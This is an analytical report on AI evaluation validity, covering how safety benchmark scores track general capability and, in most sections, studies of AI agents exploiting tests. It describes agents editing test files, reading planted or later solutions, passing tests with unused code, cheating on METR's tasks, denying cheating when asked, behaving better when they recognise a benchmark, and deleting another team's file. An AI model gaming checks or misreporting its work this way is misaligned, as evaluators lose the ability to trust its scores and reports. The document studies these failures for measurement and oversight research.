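Controlling for general capability is a more direct way to find out whether a score measures something specific. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for benchmarks of agent safety in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of other agents. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent resists instructions an attacker has planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The study covered up to 22 models, but only five completed AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison.

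The researchers computed partial rank correlations between the safety scores and three outcomes from other tests: success at simulated customer service, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). They controlled for each model's average standardized score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA Diamond. For each outcome, higher values mean better or safer behavior.

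| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge control, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

As one would hope, AgentHarm correlates strongly (0.72) with resistance to jailbreaks, which also concerns compliance with harmful requests, and has no detectable relation to task success. The correlation with jailbreak resistance is convergent evidence, although its 95 percent interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97 when the analysis allows for models that share a developer. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had been very safe, the interval would include zero.

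The evidence that AgentHarm is distinct from task success is much weaker. With 18 models, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62. The interval for the correlation between AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so the two may be substantially related. Wang and colleagues say that not finding an association does not establish discriminant validity.

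The control is also incomplete because MMLU and GPQA do not test planning or tool use. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well, and a knowledge test may not reveal the incompetence.

A small sample had already misled the researchers once. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Shi and colleagues had eight models, so a pattern that depends on a few of them deserves the same caution.

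The choice of metric also affected the correlations. R-Judge scores correlated 0.71 with MMLU when the metric gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main metric.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from general capability. The newer results are less uniform. Higher scores on the knowledge control correlated with worse behavior in the blackmail and leaking scenarios among the first 21 models (−0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40. Researchers therefore have to check whether a safety score mostly reflects capability for each benchmark and set of models. Coding evaluations need the same check, because a score that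 only tracks general progress cannot identify a particular danger.

### Two readings of the general factor

A strong general factor may help evaluators. If models improve at everything together, any good benchmark tracks the capability that matters, and a coding score can gauge progress toward automated research. But the same factor may also mean that coding scores cannot isolate the dangerous capability for which a threshold is defined.

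A measure can rise along with a danger without being specific to it. Suppose a coding score has a correlation of 0.73 with research ability, the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks. If the relationship were linear, the standard deviation of research ability among models with the same coding score would still be 68 percent of that among all models (√(1 − 0.73²)). The score would be informative, but a model could still be much better at research than its score predicts.

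Even a perfect correlation would not show where a threshold lies, because it describes how models compare, not what level they have reached. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related objection that capability indices measure a tendency to score well across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

Researchers also disagree about why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" one, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

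The difference matters for safety decisions because in the deep world, a developer could hardly make a model much better at research without also raising its coding score, so the score would give some warning. In the contingent world, specialized training could produce a dangerous research skill without raising coding scores much. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Shayanfar and colleagues cite a study by Shibaev and colleagues that found limited transfer from optimization on one coding benchmark to other evaluations, which also fits the contingent view.

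*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which could help separate the two readings. It assumes that each test item depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark, and that the two factors are uncorrelated. For a research threshold, an evaluator would need several research benchmarks with different graders, so that a specific factor could represent research and not one grader. If the research factor still predicted an outside outcome, such as how much a model speeds up real projects, once the general factor was removed, a general score would miss part of the danger. If it predicted nothing, the first reading would gain support. The study would need about 86 independent models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3.

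Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know its training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

A training experiment would avoid some of these problems. A developer could train a copy of a model further on coding tasks alone, then test both versions on research and cyber tasks not used in that training. The copy should improve on those tasks about as much as other models with the same gain in coding if we are in the deep world, and much less if we are in the contingent world. Because the two versions differ only in the added training, the comparison does not need dozens of unrelated models, though repeating it with several models would show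 whether the result is general.

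## Experiments and transcript reviews on how often agents exploit tests

Correlations between scores can miss exploits, so to measure how often agents exploit tests, researchers have to examine individual attempts or build tasks in which an exploit leaves a trace.

Agents exploit tests in two main ways. Some find the answer, for instance in a later version of the software, and submit a correct solution they did not work out. Others satisfy the grader with code that does not solve the task, for instance by handling only the cases that the tests check. Finding the answer differs from training-data contamination because it happens while the agent is working on the task, so it can affect even tasks newer than the model.

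Writing code that merely satisfies the grader and copying an existing fix call for different remedies. Better hidden tests would reject the first kind of code, but a copied fix would still pass because it is correct. Reviewers can tell where a fix came from only by checking the transcript or a log of the agent's file access. Cutting off the internet prevents much of the copying but doesn't make weak tests any stronger.

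A team at Berkeley passed eight agent benchmarks without solving their tasks, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe an automated tool that looks for such flaws. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 passed 409 (22 percent) of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models were told to pass this way but could not see the grader's code. The 22 percent is the share of tasks that an agent can exploit when it looks for a shortcut, which ordinary evaluations don't ask it to do.

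### Reviews of past transcripts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search the transcripts of its own evaluations for exploits, and people checked each successful exploit that CAISI reported. CAISI published the results in December 2025.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Exploit | Successes found |
|---|---:|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Reading a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
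| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passing the tests without a general fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| Cybench (hacking-contest puzzles) | 40 | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | 15 | Causing the required effect without using the specified flaw | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

Five models attempted each SWE-bench Verified task once, and the seven successful exploits amount to 0.3 percent of attempts. Even for o4-mini, the exploits added only one point to the score. CAISI found none by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

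In CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same tasks. In one task, the agent is supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but the grader checks only whether the server has stopped. GPT-4o overloaded the server instead. With 15 tasks, three such loopholes, each in a different task, would affect a fifth of the benchmark.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one part of the Cybench review guessed an answer at least once, some in most of their attempts, and no guess was right. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at least once, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before grading. Two models may therefore try to exploit tests equally often but differ in how much this raises their scores.

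CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, so the counts are not absolute measures of any model's behavior. Human review removed false alarms from the reported successes but could not add exploits that the tool had missed. GPT-5's count of zero on SWE-bench Verified therefore does not establish that it never exploited a task.

In a later government review, Britain's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions, at a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit it when asked, so an evaluator cannot rely on a model's own account.

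### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using tasks that agents cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, a description might imply that a function should return 2 while the altered test requires 3. Another version of each task kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. An agent can pass either version only by departing from the instructions.

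The researchers took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. A language model wrote the changes to the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any change that let the original fix or an empty submission pass. They instructed agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the two conflicted.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value. It passed 54 percent of the versions with contradictory tests, compared with 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for o3. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the short problems with one altered value.

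These rates are far above what CAISI found on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks because Zhong and colleagues let agents read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, on tasks that no honest attempt could pass. When they hid the tests, as most coding benchmarks do, the rate fell to nearly zero. The 76 percent figure describes GPT-5's behavior when it can access the tests and cannot pass them honestly, so subtracting it from an ordinary benchmark score would be a mistake.

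A pass does not prove that the agent meant to cheat. Claude Opus 4.1's stated reason for one solution was to preserve backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Agents rarely passed when the tests were hidden, and most of those passes seemed to come from code general enough to accommodate unexpected tests.

Because the researchers knew that every passing transcript contained a violation, they could also measure how many violations a monitoring model caught. Two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests improved detection very little. Its problems, like the short problems here, came from LiveCodeBench, so its finding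 agrees with the higher detection rates but does not address the lower rates on large repositories.

If CAISI's tool caught between 42 and 65 percent of the exploits in its SWE-bench transcripts, o4-mini's five successful exploits would suggest about eight to twelve actual ones, at most 2.4 percent of the tasks. At 42 percent sensitivity, a model with no detected exploits in 498 attempts could still have a true rate of about 1.4 percent. These sensitivity figures come from a different tool, and CAISI's may be better or worse. Exploits would still be uncommon on that benchmark with this many missed cases, but a handful of detections would not be a reliable basis for ranking models.

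### Planted answers

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) recorded exploits with software instead of a judge. Each of its 89 command-line tasks had an added directory containing the reference solution and the tests, and the software logged every access to those files. Five agents attempted the tasks under five prompts. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

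| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning of a leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the directory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

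Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because an evaluator can ask agents not to cheat but cannot describe a flaw that nobody has found. With about 87 runs in each cell, a rate of 16 percent has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are therefore indistinguishable, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate clearly differs from all the others. The rise in Gemini's rate after the general warning could be due to chance.

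An access does not always mean the agent tried to deceive anyone. A note in the directory, as the researchers quote it, explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Under the general warning, half the runs with an access had the first one within the first quarter of the run, which suggests that many agents came across the files while exploring rather than turning to them as a last resort.

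The log also doesn't record exploits that leave the planted files alone, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on all exploitation. As estimates of how much exploitation raises benchmark scores, however, the rates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because some agents may have read the solution and passed a task they could have solved anyway, and because the planted directory made answers easier to find than in a well-prepared test.

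The prompt can affect how often agents exploit tests as much as the choice of model does. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose prompt with a strict one on short problems with contradictory tests, the rate of exploitation fell from 92 to 1 percent for GPT-5 and from above 85 to 33 percent for o3. The same kind of change had less effect in large repositories, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 percent. Letting models stop and ask for human help worked better there, cutting the rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

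### Searches that could not succeed

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents would look for the answer to a task after it had been removed. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each of nine models attempted every task three times. The agents could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. The sandbox had no internet access and no record of later changes to the project.

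Eight of the nine models searched for the answer. Some looked for later versions in the project's history, some went through the history tool's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the disk. Gui considers each of these more severe than the one before. In the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, both MiniMax models searched in nine tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash in six, and Kimi K2.7 Code in one. A task counts if the model searched in at least one of three runs, so these figures are not rates per run.

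Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with no exploits in 60 runs. Its only recorded search was for installed packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Even if the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true exploit rate of about 5 percent. The study included no GPT models because they did not work with its harness.

Models searched mostly on hard problems. None searched on two of the simplest tasks, which were correcting an email address in a comment and adding a file-type label. Gui measured difficulty by how much rewards varied between repeated attempts, so the tasks counted as hard were those that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A task that every model failed would vary little and count as easy, though Gui had already selected tasks near the limit of what models could do.

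Some of the recorded behavior may have been innocent. Listing installed libraries falls under the most severe category, although an engineer working on a driver might need to do it. Gui allowed for package searches in the build task but counted similar searches elsewhere. In other cases the purpose was clear. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, for example, reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the repository might still contain the fix.

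None of these searches could have raised a score, because there was no answer to find. Gui attributes the searches to earlier training in environments that leaked answers. This would explain why agents kept looking, but the experiment did not vary or observe the models' training.

### A full score without the requested library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied a less obvious failure by asking Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an existing data table as a reusable library for another web framework. A library shows nothing on screen until an application uses it, so the 222 tests ran against a demonstration application.

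Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions. In the first, it worked without the tests. In the second, it could run the tests, and a prompt called them a development aid and not the goal. In the third, it could run the tests but did not receive that caution. Agents that could run the tests saw the tests' names and results but could not read the test code.

Without access to the tests, the models built real but incomplete libraries and passed 148 to 189 tests. Eleven of the twelve runs with access passed 221 or 222. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and passed 161.

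The researchers then checked whether the demonstration used the library for selecting, sorting and resizing parts of the table and for keyboard navigation. In five of GPT-5.5's six runs with access, and two of Claude's six, at least one of these functions existed only in the demonstration or appeared there as a separate copy. They confirmed this by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run whose demonstration did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change. One GPT-5.5 run contained no library.

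Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were accurate and the agents had no access to the test code. But the score did not show whether the agent had delivered the library, so the case has the same validity problem as an exploit. The case is also hard to classify from the tests alone, because the demonstration behaved correctly.

The difference between five and two runs out of six could easily be chance. The comparison with the runs that had no tests is also weaker than it looks, because none of those six agents built a demonstration, so they had nowhere to put a duplicate. The researchers wrote the demonstration afterward to score each library. The experiment does show that nearly identical scores can come from a working library, an unused one or no library at all.

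### The newest models

In early December 2026, news stories reported much lower rates of cheating in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models (e.g., Cawley, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, December 6, 2026). The figures came from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It covers 20 models, and a model's score is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

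The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, with GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8 percent. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 percent.

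The headline result compares developers, so it does not by itself show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have improved since the previous generation. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a coding test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file another team was using, which is a serious failure but would not raise the agent's score on a bug-repair benchmark.

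Low exploitation rates might also partly reflect models recognizing that they are being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable models a task with an obvious planted shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the prompt added that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same addition lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work is very tentative, according to peralice.

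Restraint during a test makes a coding score more accurate, even if the model would behave worse elsewhere, because fewer exploits count toward the score. But models may show less restraint with a weak grader, which looks less like a trap than a planted shortcut does. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across a wider set of planted shortcuts, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, yet thought that the two exploited weak graders about equally often. Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in a Terminal-Bench task. A low cheating rate on planted shortcuts is therefore limited evidence that a model's ordinary benchmark passes are genuine.

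### Differences between models, tasks and generations

Exploit rates differ between models, sometimes greatly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model on the same multi-step tasks, and the gaps in Gray Swan's results are much larger. But evaluators can't assume that a model's rate on one benchmark will hold on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on other tests and found rates of 78 to 100 percent on ImpossibleBench and at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 exploited planted answers most often and impossible tasks least often.

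Task difficulty has no consistent effect either. Roth and colleagues and Gui found more exploits on harder tasks, but ImpossibleBench found more on tasks whose original versions were easier. One explanation is that opening a planted file takes about the same effort whatever the task, whereas passing contradictory tests in a large repository may require understanding the code. Roth and colleagues counted accesses and Gui counted searches, while ImpossibleBench counted only exploits that passed the tests.

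Evidence on whether newer models exploit tests less often is also mixed. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally had higher exploit rates, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 45 percent for Opus 4.6. With a prompt against exploits, the rates were 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. These results are consistent with progress at Anthropic, but they do not establish a decline across the industry.

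Detection error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, though recognition of the test might explain part of it. Detection error could easily create or hide smaller differences, because models exploit tests in different ways. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. If two models each exploited 10 percent of tasks, and a judge caught 89 percent of one model's exploits and 42 percent of the other's, their measured rates would be 8.9 and 4.2 percent. Using those measured rates to correct the models' scores would leave more false passes in the score of the model whose exploits were harder to detect.

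## When every model exploits the same tasks

Exploits distort a comparison between two models when one uses them more than the other. If every model exploits the same tasks equally often, the better model still scores higher, but all the scores are too high, and comparing the models does not reveal this. In CAISI's review of CVE-Bench, several models used the same loopholes. Equal rates are a simplification, since exploit rates vary widely overall, but assuming them helps show which kinds of evidence can detect inflated scores.

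### What a shared exploit does to scores

Let c be a model's honest success rate, the share of attempts it would pass by doing the intended work. Let f be the share of attempts that end in a successful exploit, and suppose that f is the same for every model and does not depend on how hard a task is. The remaining attempts, a share of 1 − f, succeed at the honest rate. If the grader counts exploits as successes, the expected score is

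S = f + (1 − f)c = c + f(1 − c)

With f = 0.3, a model with an honest rate of 0.20 scores 0.44, and one with an honest rate of 0.60 scores 0.72. The weaker model gains 0.24 and the stronger one 0.12, because the weaker one has more failures that exploits can turn into passes. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28.

Educational testers use the same formula for guessing in multiple-choice exams. If each question has four options, a pupil who knows nothing gets about a quarter of them right, while a pupil who knows most of the answers gains little by guessing. The examiner can calculate the expected score from guessing using the number of options, but nobody knows f for a coding benchmark in advance.

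The formula also applies when every model always exploits the same 30 percent of tasks and never exploits the others, as long as the exploited tasks are, on average, as hard as the rest.

Because f is constant, S rises linearly with c, so the models stay in the same order and their scores keep the same correlation with any outside measure. If honest success correlates 0.6 with how often maintainers accept a model's patches, so does the inflated score. Partial correlations and factor analyses are computed from these correlations, so they do not change either. Convergent evidence therefore cannot reveal the inflation, however many measures agree.

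A second benchmark may have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found a few structural defects that recur across benchmarks. Many run the agent and the grader in the same file system, and several leave the answers where the agent can read them. An agent that looks for answers will score higher than it should on all of these benchmarks.

The correlations stay exactly the same only for expected scores. With 100 attempts per model, the gap of 0.40 between true scores is about 6.3 standard errors, while the gap of 0.28 between inflated scores is about 4.2, so noise accounts for more of the observed differences between models. Observed correlations would fall slightly, but an evaluator would see only a somewhat less reliable benchmark.

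Test developers also check for differential item functioning, which means that an item favors one group. They compare people with the same total score and see whether one group passes the item more often. The same method could catch an exploit that only one company's models use. But an exploit that every model uses raises all their pass rates, so the task just looks easy.

### Three ways to score an exploit

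An evaluator who finds an exploit can count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure or discard it. The right choice depends on what the agent would have achieved without the exploit. The table shows the scores of a model that has an honest success rate of 0.40 and uses exploits in 30 percent of its attempts.

| When the agent exploits | As successes | As failures | Discarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
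| Whether or not it could pass honestly | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Only on tasks it would have failed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Only on tasks it would have passed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

An agent that comes across the answer while exploring the files may use it whether or not it needs to. It would have passed 40 percent of those attempts anyway, so discarding them leaves a fair sample and the correct score. An agent that exploits only as a last resort would have failed every attempt in which it exploited. In the table, it exploits half of the 60 percent of tasks it cannot do. Counting those exploits as failures gives the correct score, while discarding them removes only failures and makes the score too high. If an agent exploits only to save effort on tasks it could do, counting exploits as successes gives the correct score.

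In general, if F is the score with exploits counted as failures and q is the share of exploited attempts that the agent would otherwise have passed, then

c = F + fq

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the honest rate is between the score with exploits counted as failures and the score with exploits counted as successes. If F is 0.28 and f is 0.3, the honest rate is between 0.28 and 0.58, whatever the value of q.

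Evidence about q is mixed. Roth and colleagues found that many agents opened planted answers early in a run, before they could have known whether they needed them, but Gui's agents searched for missing answers mostly on hard problems. The right rule may therefore differ between benchmarks, and even between tasks in one benchmark.

The scores in the table apply only if the evaluator finds every exploit. If an agent uses exploits whether or not it needs them, and a review finds only half of them, the agent's score rises from 0.28 to 0.43 when detected exploits count as failures, and from 0.40 to 0.51 when they are discarded.

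The value of f also depends on how an exploit is defined. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty systems, a language model gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 marks an attempt, which includes harmless probing for solution files. A score of at least 0.85 marks an exploit, which is successful only if the run also passed. Only successful exploits belong in f. Excluding every run at or above 0.3 would also remove honest passes by agents that had only looked for solution files.

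### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule made an unusually large difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that a task disallows. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had run in the same harness.

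*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR usually handles exploits. Language models, keyword searches and manual checks flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. METR's standard rule counts exploits as failures, but for Sol it also published the time horizon under the other two rules.

| Exploits | Time horizon | 95% interval |
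|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A shared exploit rate can stretch a horizon a great deal. On the curve METR fits, with true horizon h and slope b, the observed pass rate reaches half at

h × 2^(−ln(1 − 2f)/b)

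With a slope of 1, an exploit rate of 10 percent multiplies the horizon by about 1.2, a rate of 30 percent by 1.9 and a rate of 40 percent by 3.1. At 50 percent the pass rate never falls below half, so there is no finite horizon. A 24-fold increase would require exploits in 49 percent of attempts if they were spread evenly over all task lengths. More likely, many of Sol's exploits were on long tasks, which largely determine a strong model's horizon. This fits METR's remark that discarding the exploits left no data for several informative long tasks.

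METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. No task in its collection is longer than 30 hours, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so the two higher figures are extrapolations. Discarding exploits would be fair only if the exploited tasks were representative, and here they included some of the longest. The lowest estimate assumes that, without cheating, Sol would have failed every attempt in which it cheated, and the interval of 5 to 40 hours does not include the uncertainty about that assumption.

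OpenAI's explanation of Sol's behavior doesn't settle which rule is best. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI blamed "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to read instructions too permissively. An overeager agent might cheat mainly when it is stuck, which would favor counting exploits as failures. An agent that assumes shortcuts are allowed might also take them on tasks it could do without them. OpenAI was describing its employees' coding tasks, and Sol may have cheated for different reasons on METR's tasks.

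METR relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe Sol would enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with the trend and found the improvement on trend. For Sol, METR had to rely partly on the trend in place of a measurement. That is a weaker argument, because a trend in earlier models can't show whether a new model departs from it.

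The other benchmark scores might also have included exploits. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the software developer jumploops (2026) describes reaching 94 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a home-made harness before discovering that Sol had started to cheat. This shows that Sol's exploits were not confined to METR's tasks, though not that the scores OpenAI gave METR were inflated.

METR's conclusion may still be correct. An 11.3-hour horizon is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the Critical threshold requires far more than long software tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

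### Do inflated scores err toward caution?

One defense of counting exploits as successes is that it can only raise a model's score, so a model that scores below a danger level must also have an honest success rate below it. This is correct when a pass rate is compared with a fixed limit, provided the tasks do not also produce false failures. For example, a model with an honest success rate of 0.20 and a score of 0.44 is below a limit of 0.50 by either measure.

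A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. In March, METR (2026) tested how sensitive its estimates were by changing the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Exploits on short tasks could lower a horizon in the same way.

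Exploits also distort comparisons with people, because human scores don't include them. Suppose engineers pass 70 percent of a set of tasks by doing the intended work. A model that passes 60 percent honestly and exploits 30 percent of the rest scores 72 percent and appears to outperform them. Overestimating the model can lead evaluators to disregard a real warning later, even though it may seem cautious. Users will notice that the model is not as good as an engineer, and the evaluators may then raise the limit or stop trusting the test.

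METR's time horizons depend on a similar comparison. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. If models pass a ten-hour task in a few minutes by finding the answer, the calculation still counts it as a pass on ten hours' work.

Exploits also make a test saturate sooner. A model with an exploit rate of 0.3 scores 90 percent when its honest rate is only 86 percent, and with an exploit rate of 0.5 it needs an honest rate of only 80 percent. Replacing a saturated test takes time, and METR already lacked enough hard tasks to set an upper limit on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5. For Sol, the supposedly cautious estimate of more than 270 hours was too high to be reassuring, but it wasn't reliable enough to show danger.

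The defense also fails when evaluators compare models whose exploit rates differ. Suppose an older model has an honest rate of 0.40 and an exploit rate of 0.30, while a newer one has an honest rate of 0.55 and an exploit rate of 0.02. Their inflated scores are 0.58 and 0.56. The newer model appears slightly worse even though its honest rate is 15 points higher, so it might not get a fresh risk analysis. This is a realistic concern if the newest models cheat much less often, as Cawley reports.

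A constant exploit rate distorts the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. If all the models' success curves have the same slope, it multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the same pattern for errors in human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test errors caused by exploits.

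A rising exploit rate makes steady growth in horizons appear to accelerate, as it does with pass rates. Suppose four successive models have true horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and exploit rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent. With a slope of 1, their horizons would appear to be 1, 2.3, 5.7 and 15.1 hours, which is almost four doublings instead of three.

Finally, the defense doesn't apply to METR's usual figures, which count exploits as failures. Under that scoring rule, the estimate is too low whenever a model cheats on a task it could have done. Underestimating is the dangerous error in a rule-out argument because it can lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a capability. Also publishing an estimate that counts exploits as successes shows how much the conclusion depends on the scoring rule, even when neither estimate is accurate.

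### Exploits as evidence of a dangerous skill

Counting an exploit only as a failure may discard evidence about other dangers. Sol's attempt to learn about hidden tests through its submissions resembles an attack on a computer system. In an early version of a task in *Incident-Arena*, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. A model that can do this has some of the skills relevant to a cybersecurity threshold, whether or not it can repair the software.

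Other exploits, such as reading a solution that someone left in a folder or overloading a server, take almost no skill. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model with no ability in a benchmark's subject can often score close to 100 percent with a few hundred lines of simple commands. The number of exploits is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and evaluators have to look at how each one worked.

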